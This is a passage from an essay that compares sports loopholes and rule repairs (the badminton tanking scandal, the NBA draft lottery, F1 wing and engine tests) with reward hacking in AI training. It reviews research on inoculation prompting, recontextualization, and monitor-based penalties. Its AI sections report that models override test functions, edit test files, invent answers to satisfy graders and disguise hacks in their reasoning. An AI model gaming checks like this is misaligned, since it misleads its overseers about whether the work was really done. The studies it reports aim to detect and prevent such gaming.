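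Two older cases support the argument less well. When England toured Australia in 1932–33, its fast bowlers aimed at the batters' bodies and placed fielders close by to catch the deflections, a tactic called Bodyline. In 1981 New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a one-day match, and an Australian bowler, on his captain's orders, rolled the ball along the ground so that the batter couldn't hit it over the boundary for six. Both tactics were legal at the time, and both still make people angry. Both captains went ahead despite the spirit of cricket, and the authorities later changed the laws.

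A.H. considers this part of how the spirit works. When someone tries a new tactic, players and the public argue about it. They may accept it, as they accepted the switch hit, in which a batter swaps from right-handed to left-handed as the bowler runs in. They may demand a new law, as they did after Bodyline. Or the tactic may stay legal but disreputable. For instance, a bowler can run out a batter who leaves the bowler's end too early, but by custom should give a warning first.

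More of the spirit of cricket is also written down than A.H. suggests. According to MCC's *Spirit of Cricket*, the London club, which maintains the laws, added a preamble on the subject in 2000 after two former England captains, Ted Dexter and Colin Cowdrey, campaigned for it. Cowdrey's son Chris recalls in Wisden's *The Spirit of Cricket* (2024) that the two men sensed umpires were losing the players' respect, so the norm may already have been weakening when MCC wrote it down. The wording is broad. ICC's *Men's Test Match Preamble* (2017), the version used by cricket's world governing body, gives captains the main responsibility for fair play, which is little help when the captains disagree. Cricket Australia lists specific offences, such as advancing aggressively towards an umpire or distracting an opponent with persistent clapping.

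### Can players game a vague rule?

Readers of A.H.'s post disputed whether vagueness protects a game. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that it matters who moves first. A rule-maker who writes precise rules moves first, and players can search the text for gaps. A judge who waits to see what the players do, and then decides by unstated standards, moves second and is much harder to game. Referees do some of both, since they apply fixed rules but have room for judgement.

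The main objection was that players can study the judge. Suppose a team gains 10 points from a doubtful tactic if people accept it and loses 30 if they condemn it. The tactic is worth trying whenever the chance of condemnation is below 25 percent. A team that expects condemnation half the time and cannot tell one doubtful tactic from another will avoid them all, but a team that can predict public opinion will use the tactics people are likely to accept.

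AI systems in training get far more practice at predicting a judge than any cricketer does. The model that judged the Qwen Team's web pages also did so after they were produced, and no rule rewarded length, but the system in training still learned that longer code raised its score. A.H. concedes that players could in principle game the spirit of cricket, and so says only that it "resists" Goodhart's law, though predicting a whole sport's opinion is much harder than finding a gap in a written rule.

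Another commenter pointed out that vague rules are also hard to teach. Nobody teaches children football by withholding the rules and telling them only whether each thing they did was legal. A rule-maker who explains what good play looks like has probably explained enough for players to game it. This commenter thought that cricket works because its players cooperate, and that the judge's second move contributes little. If so, cricket supports the case for having players who care about the game, and vague rules would do little to help a rule-maker whose players don't.

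Such cooperation can end quickly. In a 1908 baseball game, a hit by one of Fred Merkle's teammates seemed to have won the game for the New York Giants. Merkle, who was on first base, followed the custom of the time and did not run to second. The Chicago Cubs got the ball and touched second base, the umpire enforced the written rule, and the run did not count. Football also has a code of fair play, but players still dive, presumably because they gain more from a penalty kick than they lose in reputation. A norm can even work against the rule-maker. Ice hockey's rules forbid fighting, yet many players, coaches and fans consider it part of the spirit of the game.

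### Losing on purpose at the 2012 Olympics

Badminton's written rules require players to do their best to win. A new group stage in the doubles at the 2012 London Olympics tested this norm, because a pair could now lose a match and still advance. China's top seeds, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, played South Korea's Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na when both pairs had already qualified. Players on both sides repeatedly served into the net or hit wide, and the crowd booed them off the court. By losing, the Chinese pair ensured they could not meet the second seeds, also from China, before the final, WGBH (2012) reported. If both pairs had reached the final, China would have won gold and silver.

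The Badminton World Federation disqualified four women's pairs, one from China, one from Indonesia and two from South Korea. According to Sky Sports' *Players thrown out* (2012), the charges included "not using one's best efforts to win a match". The charge was plainly true of the match, but the players may well have been trying to get as far as possible in the tournament. A writer in The Conversation put most of the blame on the format. Gail Emms, a former Olympic silver medallist, said in NDTV's *London Games shine light on badminton intrigue* that many people had pointed out the loophole beforehand.

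Three months later the federation also changed the format. It kept the group stage, as WFAE's *Badminton Takes Swing At Avoiding Repeat Of London Scandal* (2012) noted. But from the 2016 Games, pairs that finished second in their groups would enter a further draw to decide their next opponents, while group winners would have fixed places. The Hindu quoted the federation's secretary-general, Thomas Lund, as saying that the change would ensure nobody ever saw such a spectacle again. The change weakens the incentive to lose on purpose, because a pair that does so can no longer choose its next opponent. But a pair might still prefer the draw if winning the group meant facing a very strong opponent next.

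The federation did not rely on the norm alone, even though its written rules required players to try, the players knew this, and the federation could expel them from the Olympics.

### Training on cheating without learning to cheat

AI developers can influence their models much more directly than a sports federation can influence its players. They can leave a flawed reward in place and change what the model learns from it. Training strengthens the link between a prompt and the rewarded response. If a model is rewarded for rigging a test after an ordinary request for code, it learns to rig tests when people ask for code. If the prompt had told it to rig the test, the same reward would mostly have taught it to follow instructions.

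Inoculation prompting uses this difference. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts and example answers, some or all of which cheat.
2. The developer adds a request for the cheating to each prompt, such as an instruction to write code that passes the given test and fails on every other input.
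3. The model trains on the altered prompts and the original answers.
4. After training, users give the model ordinary prompts without the request.

A simplified calculation suggests why this could work. Suppose the model chooses between a cheating answer and an honest one, and gives the cheating answer a probability $p$ that depends on the strength of its preference, $z$. Training on the cheating answer pushes $z$ upwards in proportion to

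$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With an ordinary prompt, $p$ might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If the prompt is a request to cheat, $p$ might already be 0.8, so the push is only 0.2. The model then has less to learn, and what it does learn is tied to the request.

The results roughly fit this account. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to give better protection when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions, so the comparison was uninformative. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse. Other researchers have since attributed part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026)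 describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained the model Qwen-2-7B entirely on answers that hard-coded the result of a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better after training than before, probably because it still picked up Python syntax and learned to follow instructions. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it can be sensitive to wording. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced flattery on maths problems, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Early tests also suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on.

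Wichers and colleagues prefer this to fixing the reward because better oversight can be very expensive or impossible, especially for models whose work people find hard to judge. Their experiments did not include RL.

### Recontextualization

Recontextualization adapts the idea to RL by using two prompts for each attempt. To train a model that might learn to lie, a developer would do the following:

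1. Add an instruction to be honest to the prompt, and have the model answer.
2. Score the answer with the ordinary, flawed reward.
3. Replace the instruction to be honest with an instruction to lie.
4. Update the model as if it had given its answer to the second prompt, then repeat the process with new prompts.

A model rewarded for an honest answer learns to be honest even when told to lie, while one rewarded for a lie learns to lie when asked to. Training never rewards the model for lying after it has been told to be honest.

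The researchers who developed the method give several reasons for using it instead of trying to fix the reward. Developers can't always fix a flaw they know about. Human raters tend to prefer flattery, for example, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings from people who don't. Relabelling data also costs money. Some flaws are inherent in the type of reward, since a test can only reward code for passing the test. And a developer may have only a vague suspicion about what could go wrong, which may be enough to write a prompt but not to rewrite a reward.

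They found some support for the last point. In one experiment, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer requests that came with an easily gamed scoring rule, then trained it on its highest-scoring answers. Ordinary training made the model game the rule more. With recontextualization, the model gamed the rule less than it had before training, and a general prompt about overfitting to the criteria worked better than one that described the specific trick.

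The method depended on the contrast between the two prompts. Using the same prompt for both steps increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. Reversing the order, so that the model answered a prompt that encouraged cheating and then trained on a neutral one, strongly encouraged misbehaviour even when the reward was perfect. A developer who mixes up the prompts could therefore cause the misbehaviour that the method is meant to prevent.

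Another experiment used a lie detector that caught 70 percent of lies. The training reward was highest for a lie the detector missed, lower for the truth, and lowest for a lie it caught. Recontextualized models lied less than models with ordinary training. The researchers later found, however, that much of this benefit came from a side effect of their training algorithm, which ignored many of the altered examples and so changed the model less. Training with random prompts worked about as well. When the detector caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training did slightly better. The model deceived users in 4.4 percent of answers, compared with 6.0 percent under recontextualization. A developer with a good reward is probably better off with ordinary training.

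Recontextualization can also make models slightly worse at following instructions. This is unsurprising, because training a model on its honest answers as if it had been told to lie teaches it to disobey instructions.

### Can users bring the cheating back?

Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. One weakness they point out is that the prompt that licenses the bad behaviour is ordinary English, so any user can type it.

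Users can sometimes trigger a model's bad behavior without using the exact prompt from its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. These models behaved well in standard tests but badly under several other prompts, including a harmless one.

Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger by inventing a word for the behaviour. They added a new token (a unit of text that a language model reads) to the model's vocabulary, taught the model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, and used it as the inoculation prompt. They deleted the token before deployment so that users could not type it. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports with an English inoculation prompt, 32 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned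 when that prompt was typed. With the invented token, the figure was 0.1 percent.

The method also worked on examples of reward hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same model scored 78.4 for gaming a stated metric after ordinary training, 16.9 after training with an English inoculation prompt and 15.4 with the token. The method failed on flattery and harassment. On two other models, an attacker with access to the weights could bring back part of the reckless behaviour by searching for an unusual enough prompt.

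Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it, which limits how far the method changes the player. An inoculated model plays fairly only when its prompt doesn't permit cheating, and another round of ordinary training on the same loophole would probably teach it to cheat again.

### Comparisons with penalties and filtered data

Africa and Holmes also say that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in RL. The experiments they cite trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would check the answer, run_tests(). If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one, and the model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09 percent of answers, but in every run without inoculation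 it learned to do so within about 100 training steps.

The researchers compared three remedies, running each version three times. The first penalized the model when a monitor flagged an answer as a hack, and the second screened out flagged answers so that the model learned nothing from them. The researchers tested both with several monitors, including a perfect one, deliberately less accurate copies of it, and a probe, which looks for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. The third remedy, inoculation, needed no monitor.

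| Remedy | Answers that hacked after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, 90%-accurate monitor | 15% on average, with one run of three failing |
| Penalty, probe (about 80% accurate) | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to nearly complete, depending on the run |

With a perfect monitor, penalties and screening even produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The most protective inoculation prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

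The 90-percent monitor may have failed because the penalty was too small. It equalled the reward for a correct answer, which we can call 1. If the monitor flags nine in ten hacks and wrongly flags one in ten honest answers, a hack earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ on average, while an honest failure earns $-0.1$. A model that cannot solve a problem therefore does better by hacking. A penalty above 1.25 would reverse this.

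This clearly favors changing the reward, but only where a monitor can recognize the hack. Replacing a named function is easy to spot, yet a language model used as the monitor was only about 50 percent accurate during training. Using it as a penalty still prevented most hacking, but substantially reduced programming ability.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with number puzzles. The model has to reach a target by combining the given numbers, using each once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. A separate program checks the arithmetic, so the researchers can measure exactly how often the model cheats.

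They first had their models imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of them, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this and a round of RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 percent of puzzles in the final evaluation. Khalifa and colleagues then tried four remedies on that model, and all of them brought cheating below 20 percent. They differed in how well the model still solved puzzles:

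- Prompts that forbade tampering cut the cheating faster than penalties did, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. The strict version reduced its success to zero, and the milder one left it at about 40 percent.
- Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the prompt. Success fell early in training and only partly recovered, perhaps because a model that spends its training rigging tests gets little practice at arithmetic.
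- Penalties for detected cheating allowed success to recover and keep improving.
- Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78 percent of puzzles, the best result of the four.

The penalties worked even though they left some incentive to cheat. Cheating still earned a reward of $1-p$, where the penalty $p$ was at most 0.75. An honest attempt therefore had a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of solving the puzzle honestly was above $1-p$, which was 25 percent for the largest penalty.

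The filtered data, which Khalifa and colleagues present as an alternative to inoculation, is arguably the best evidence here for changing the player. The reward and the loophole stayed the same during RL, and the model did not exploit the loophole because it had not been taught to cheat beforehand. This result may not extend far. Two of the eight models they tested learned to cheat in RL without any bad examples, and filtering cannot help with a loophole that a model discovers on its own. Filtering also requires someone to check every example correctly once, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for large programs.

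### Telling a model not to cheat

The simplest way to change a player's behaviour is to ask. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried this in June 2025 by varying the wording of a task on which a model often cheated. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
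| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these requests made much difference, and the smaller gaps could be chance. A threat may work better. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten attempts at a similar task, and clearer instructions did not help. A warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification cut this to three in ten, but the test was very small, and the project's author called the effect brittle.

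These models are old, but newer work points the same way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models playing word games and puzzles sometimes hacked even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prompts that forbade hacking during RL delayed and reduced it in the four models tested, but did not prevent it. Under these prompts, the models often hid or disguised what they were doing in their written reasoning. One could still identify the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

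*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports the broadest test, with eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that each summary exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and made up a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

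They then tried two remedies that leave the scoring alone. One lets the model skip a task it cannot do, or stop work on a programming problem whose tests contain a mistake. This is like the appeals in the court-like design, but without a judge. In the setting with the missing article, it reduced gaming to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. It worked less well on the programming problems. Averaged over the three settings with impossible tasks, it helped a lot with OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made no difference or did slight harm with the others.

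The other remedy was to tell the model not to use the specific exploit, for example not to hard-code the test cases. This lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming exploits declined only a little. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to help less in practice, because developers can't forbid an exploit they don't know about.

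They also compared four pairs of open models before and after RL that trained them to reason. Specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models often could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat.

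## How long rule changes in sport hold

The Patriots fan who described American football's cycle of exploit and repair gave no dates, so we can't tell from the account whether the repairs last. For most famous loopholes, though, we know roughly when the rules first allowed the tactic, when someone used it, when rivals copied it and when the league stopped it. This sequence can take anywhere from a day to several decades.

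### Quick repairs

The NHL closed one loophole within a day. In a playoff game on 13 April 2008, Sean Avery of the New York Rangers stood in front of the New Jersey goalkeeper, Martin Brodeur, turned his back on the play and waved his stick and hands in Brodeur's face. Hockey players often block a goalkeeper's view, but they normally face the play and watch the puck. The next day the league announced that it would treat what Avery had done as unsportsmanlike conduct, with a two-minute penalty. It didn't need a vote because it was interpreting an existing rule.

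The NFL took about ten weeks to stop a trick the New England Patriots used in a playoff game against the Baltimore Ravens on 10 January 2015. Only some of the eleven attackers may catch a pass. Shirt numbers normally show which ones, but a player can change status for one play by reporting to the referee. The Patriots, 14 points behind, had a running back report as ineligible and line up out wide, where defenders expect a receiver, while an eligible player stood where a blocker usually stands. The Ravens covered the wrong man, and the Patriots came back to win 35–31. In March the clubs ruled that a player who gives up eligibility this way must line up close to the ball, among the blockers.

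The Patriots also repeatedly sent a defender to leap over the line of blockers and stop a kick. They did this successfully in two seasons, and other clubs began to try it, according to the New England Patriots' *Notable 2017 NFL rule changes* (2017). Kicking teams were already learning to block the leaper and might have countered the tactic without a rule change, but the clubs banned it in March 2017, mainly for safety.

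How quickly a league reacts depends on when it finds out. On 2 September 2026, Zucker (2026), in *Patriots' Clever Visual Illusion During Opponent Field Goals Spotlighted in Trending Photos*, reported that Ryan Paganetti, a former analyst for NFL clubs, had discovered a tactic at the Patriots' stadium. When opponents lined up a kick, the video board behind the goalposts showed a picture of goalposts, which made the real ones harder to pick out. The tactic dated from Bill Belichick's time as coach, which ended in January 2024. It was still legal on 3 September, according to Florio (2026), in *Patriots' video tactic for field goals was, and still is, legal*. By 19 September the league had banned it, according to Smith (2026), in *NFL will no longer allow Patriots to use video board*. The ban came within 17 days of the publicity, but years after the tactic was first used.

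Publicity also spread the idea. *Miami of Ohio penalized for Patriots-style video board trickery* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials penalized a college team in November for similar trickery during a field-goal attempt. It isn't clear that the illusion ever worked, since, as Zucker points out, kickers in New England also have to deal with cold and wind.

The NFL has had more trouble with kickoffs. It redesigned them in 2024 to encourage returns, and clubs have been looking for advantages in the details. The league sent a memo to stop teams from laying the ball flat on the kicking tee, according to NBC Sports' *NFL tells teams they can’t place the ball flat*. In November 2025, penalties let the Dallas Cowboys kick off from the 50-yard line, and they deliberately kicked the ball out of bounds, which put the Kansas City Chiefs on their own 25-yard line, according to CBS Sports' *NFL Competition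 Committee approves five rule changes for 2026 season* (2026). If the Cowboys had kicked the ball into the end zone and the Chiefs had not returned it, the Chiefs would normally have started at the 35, under a change listed by the New England Patriots (2025). The clubs removed the advantage for 2026. That September, Florio (2026) reported in *Rules permit 12th player to hold ball on kickoffs without tee* that a team could use an extra player to hold the ball. These tricks rely on different clauses, so this looks more like clubs working out a new rule than like one loophole reappearing.

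### Loopholes that leagues left open

Teams can also take decades to exploit a rule. The NBA introduced the three-point line in 1979, and the shot's value was easy to calculate. A player who makes 40 percent of long two-point shots scores 0.8 points per attempt, and needs to make only 27 percent of three-pointers to match that. Yet teams took fewer than 3 three-pointers per 100 possessions in the first season, and thirty years later they took about 20. The rate reached 34 by 2019–20, after Stephen Curry and the Golden State Warriors had won championships with long-range shooting.

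Coaches may have doubted the numbers, and players who had grown up without the three-point line had to learn the shot. Teams also had to find ways to create more good three-pointers, since a forced three can be worse than an easy two. Because the league wanted some long-range shooting, it is not obvious when it should call the tactic a loophole. The league has complained about the number of three-pointers but kept the line.

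In 2005 the NFL stopped forbidding players to push a ball-carrier, largely because officials rarely enforced the ban. Seventeen years later, the Philadelphia Eagles began regularly using the "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind. Other clubs copied the play, mostly with less success. It worked 82 percent of the time in the 2024 season, according to *How To Kill Draft Lotteries Without Encouraging Tanking* (Russell, 2025).

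The Green Bay Packers proposed a ban on the play in March 2025. Russell reports that coaches couldn't tell what the wording covered. One asked whether players could still push a quarterback who moved behind a different blocker, and nobody had defined how soon after the snap counted as "immediately". In May, 22 clubs voted for a revised ban and 10 against, two votes short of the 24 required. The play appears to remain legal in the 2026 season, for which CTV News (2026) lists only a handful of visible rule changes. Russell thinks the clubs should keep the play legal, since any of them can use it or study the 18 percent of attempts that failed.

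### Javelins and swimsuits

Competitors can also exploit the rules through their equipment. In July 1984 the East German Uwe Hohn threw a javelin 104.80 metres, and officials worried that stadiums would soon be too small. Javelins also tended to land flat, which caused arguments over whether a throw counted. From April 1986 the sport's international federation required the centre of gravity of men's javelins to be four centimetres further forward, so that the nose dropped sooner. The first world record with the new design was 85.74 metres, 19 metres shorter than Hohn's.

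The new specification left manufacturers some freedom over the surface. They roughened the tail with paint, holes or dimples, which changed the airflow and regained some of the lost distance. In 1991 Seppo Räty of Finland threw such a javelin 96.96 metres, recovering 11 of the lost 19 metres, though better throwing probably contributed. The federation banned rough tails at the end of that year and cancelled records set with them, which took the world record back to 89.58 metres. In 1996 Jan Železný threw a legal javelin 98.48 metres. By then athletes had regained most of the distance without rough tails, but they were still short of Hohn's mark.

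Swimming had a similar problem with suits that its federation, FINA, had approved. In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a suit with polyurethane panels that compressed the body and reduced drag. Rival manufacturers followed in 2009 with suits made entirely of polyurethane, and swimmers set 43 world records at that summer's world championships in Rome. FINA had voted just before the races to allow only textile suits from January 2010. It also limited how much of the body a suit could cover.

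Nobody broke a world record in a 50-metre pool in 2010, which suggests the ban removed most of the suits' advantage. Manufacturers still look for faster fabrics, but nothing since has had a comparable effect. FINA let the 2008 and 2009 records stand, so later swimmers had to compete with times set in suits they could no longer wear.

### Losing for draft picks

The NBA has been trying for more than forty years to remove the incentive to lose on purpose, which Americans call tanking. The incentive comes from the draft, in which clubs take turns each summer to choose new players. The league gives weak clubs better picks to help them catch up, so a club with no chance of a title can gain by losing. From 1966, the worst club in each conference flipped a coin for the first pick.

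In 1984, the Houston Rockets were suspected of losing on purpose to improve their draft position. They won 24 of their first 60 games, then lost 17 of the last 22. In one late defeat, a 36-year-old who averaged less than 13 minutes a game played all 53, according to CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery*. The Rockets won the coin flip for the first pick and took Hakeem Olajuwon, a future great. That June, the league announced a lottery that would give all seven clubs that missed the playoffs an equal chance at each of the top seven picks. Bob Ferry, general manager of the Washington Bullets, warned that a club likely to barely make the playoffs might now prefer to miss them.

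The economists Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon used these changes as a natural experiment. They compared the 1983–84 season, which had the coin flip, with 1984–85, which had equal odds, and 1989–90, after the NBA had again given worse clubs better odds. Clubs already out of the playoffs lost more often than expected for their quality in the first and third of these seasons, but not in the second. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* describes the evidence as strong. Three seasons is a small sample, but an unrelated trend is unlikely to have fallen and risen with the incentive.

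The later history follows from what a club could gain at each end of the lottery. The table shows the chance of getting the first pick, calculated from the odds that CBS Sports lists.

| Drafts | Chance for the worst record | Gain from finishing last instead of second-last | Gain from just entering the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | 50% (worst in each conference) | 50 points, within a conference | None |
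| 1985–89 | 14.3%, later 11.1% | None | 14.3 points, later 11.1 |
| 1990–93 | 16.7% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1994–2018 | 25% | About 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2019–26 | 14% | None | 0.5 points |
| 2027–29 | 5.4% | None | 2.7 points |

In 1993 the Orlando Magic won the NBA draft lottery for the second year running, despite having won half their games and holding only one of the 66 balls. Other clubs objected that the draft was supposed to help weak teams. The NBA responded in 1994 by raising the worst club's chance of winning the lottery to 25 percent, which increased the incentive to lose. Few people in the league called for reform over the next two decades.

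In 2013 the Philadelphia 76ers began several seasons of losing on purpose, trading good players for future draft picks. The idea was not new, but CBS Sports argues that it had become affordable because the league depended less on ticket sales. The league's national television contracts brought in $9 million a season in the mid-1970s and $942.5 million by 2012–13. If CBS Sports is right, a change outside the rules made an old loophole more profitable.

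The NBA proposed flatter draft lottery odds in 2014, but only 17 of the 30 clubs voted for them, six short of the required three-quarters. Sam Presti of the Oklahoma City Thunder had reportedly persuaded others that clubs in small cities needed high picks to rebuild. A milder version passed in 2017 by 28 votes to 1, with one abstention. From the 2019 draft, the three worst clubs each had a 14 percent chance of the first pick.

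CBS Sports concludes that this helped cause some of the most widespread tanking in NBA history, because clubs in the middle of the lottery now had better odds than before. But a club's incentive to lose depends on how much its odds improve when it drops a place. By that measure, the reform reduced the incentive for the worst clubs and raised it only from about the eighth-worst onwards. The gain from dropping from sixth-worst to fifth-worst fell from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5, while the gain from dropping from tenth-worst to ninth-worst rose from 0.6 to 1.5. The reform also made bad luck worse for the club with the worst record, which could now fall to the fifth pick instead of the fourth.

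Rules written without the lottery in mind also mattered. Labour agreements in 2017 and 2023 let clubs offer their own players larger contract extensions, so fewer stars became available to sign and the draft became a more valuable source of talent. It is hard to separate the effect of these agreements on tanking from the effect of the new lottery odds.

By the 2025–26 season, five clubs were winning fewer than 18 percent of their games after the midseason break, which had never happened before, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). The league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for resting two leading players in the fourth quarter of two games, one of which Utah still won. Utah kept its draft pick that year only if the pick fell in the top eight, so it would probably have lost the pick if it had won too many games.

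In May 2026 the clubs voted 29–1 for what the NBA calls the 3-2-1 lottery. Of the ten clubs that miss both the playoffs and the play-in (a short tournament for the last playoff places), the three worst get two balls each and the other seven get three. The ninth and tenth seeds in each conference also get two each, and the losers of the games between the seventh and eighth seeds get one each. There are 37 balls in all, so three balls give a club an 8.1 percent chance of the first pick. A club near the bottom now has a better chance of the first pick if it wins enough games to finish above the last three places.

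The new odds still give clubs a reason to lose at other points in the standings. A club that finishes just outside the play-in has three lottery balls, while one that just gets in has two, so a weak tenth seed might prefer to drop a place. This is close to what Ferry predicted in 1984. Finishing in the bottom three also still offers some protection, because only those clubs can't fall below the twelfth pick.

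After changing the draft lottery odds many times, the NBA has also given itself wider powers to punish clubs it judges to be tanking. It can lower a club's odds, move its picks or impose fines that could reach $10 million, according to theScore.

*How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* (Bellus, 2026) reports that betting markets expected clubs to be more evenly matched in the first season under the new rules. If tanking declines, the lottery may not be the only cause. CBS Sports notes that the next few drafts may be weak and that several tanking clubs are about ready to start winning. The rules expire after the 2029 draft unless the clubs renew them.

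The NBA can't easily solve this by adjusting the lottery odds. Suppose a lottery uses only this season's records, and the club with the $k$-th worst record has a chance $p_k$ of getting the first pick. If $p_k$ is larger than $p_{k+1}$ for any $k$, a club in position $k+1$ with nothing else to play for gains by losing. If all the chances are equal, the worst club gets no more help than the others, and a club on the edge of the lottery still gains by entering it. If the chances fall towards the bottom of the standings, as they now do, the worst clubs get less help than better ones. Highley, a researcher quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), expects the 3-2-1 system to end tanking but doubts that it will help a truly bad team improve.

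Other designs try to make the help a club gets from the draft depend less on a single season's results. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026) proposes one based on the assumption that clubs would rather succeed in the playoffs than enter the lottery. That may be false in years with exceptional young players, so the proposal includes a way to identify when clubs value the lottery more and then admit some playoff clubs to it.

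### Passing the test in Formula 1

In Formula 1 the rule-maker can inspect every car, yet the same loophole keeps returning. The governing body, the FIA, wants wings to stay rigid on the track. A wing that bends back on a fast straight creates less drag, then springs back to press the car down in the corners. But every wing bends a little, so inspectors apply a set load to a stationary car in the garage and check that the wing barely moves. A wing can pass this test and still bend more than the FIA intends during a race.

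The force of the air on a wing grows with the square of the car's speed $v$:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, v^2 C A$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ is the wing's area and $C$ is a number that depends on its shape. Suppose the force at 150 kilometres an hour equals the test load, and the wing bends by 10 millimetres, exactly the limit. At 300 kilometres an hour the force is four times as large, so a wing that acts like an ordinary spring bends by 40 millimetres. Designers can make the wing bend even more at speed, and still pass the test, by arranging the layers of carbon fibre so that it is stiff where inspectors push and more flexible elsewhere.

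After rivals complained about Red Bull's front wing in 2010, the FIA doubled the test load from 50 to 100 kilograms and the permitted movement from 10 to 20 millimetres. A wing that bends in proportion to the load would pass both tests or fail both, so the new test could catch only a wing that became softer under a heavier load, and Red Bull's wing passed. In May 2021 Lewis Hamilton, who drove for Mercedes, pointed out that Red Bull's rear wing tilted backwards on the straights. Within weeks the FIA introduced harder tests and had teams put dots on their wings so that on-board cameras could show the movement.

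In September 2024 cameras showed part of McLaren's rear wing lifting at high speed, which opened a small gap and reduced drag. The wing had passed the FIA's tests, but McLaren agreed to change it after talking to the FIA. The FIA tightened the rear-wing tests early in 2025. In June it cut the permitted movement of the front wing under a 100-kilogram load from 15 millimetres to 10. McLaren came first and second in the next race. The tests have probably reduced how much wings can bend without reducing the advantage of bending as much as the tests allow.

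A dispute over engines in 2026 had the same cause. New rules lowered the limit on the compression ratio from 18 to 16. This ratio is the volume of a cylinder with the piston at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume with the piston at the top, and a higher ratio gets more work from the same fuel. Officials measured it with the engine at ambient temperature, but a racing engine runs much hotter. Metal parts expand as they warm, so a suitable design could bring the piston slightly closer to the top of the cylinder and raise the ratio.

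Raising a Formula 1 engine's compression ratio from 16 to 18 requires only a tiny change. Each of the six cylinders has a volume of about 267 cubic centimetres. If $V_c$ is the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke, the compression ratio is $(267+V_c)/V_c$. A ratio of 16 leaves 17.8 cubic centimetres and a ratio of 18 leaves 15.7. In a cylinder 80 millimetres wide, that difference is about 0.4 millimetres of height. In the standard formula for an idealized engine, efficiency is $1-r^{-0.4}$ for a compression ratio $r$, so the higher ratio gives about 2 percent more work from the same fuel. This gain is worth having because hundredths of a second can decide the starting order.

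Rival manufacturers suspected Mercedes in particular, and argued that a car must obey the rules at all times, including when hot. Mercedes maintained that its engine was legal. As a compromise, the FIA decided to measure engines both cold and at 130 degrees Celsius from June 2026, and only at 130 degrees from 2027. The hot test is much closer to the intended goal, but it still checks only one temperature, which designers now know.

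### Formats that reward losing

Some incentives to lose come from the structure of a competition, so adjusting points or penalties will not remove them. In *Winning by Losing* (2018), Dmitry Dagaev and Konstantin Sonin proved that a team can be better off losing a match under common versions of systems where clubs can qualify for the same international tournament through either a league or a knockout cup.

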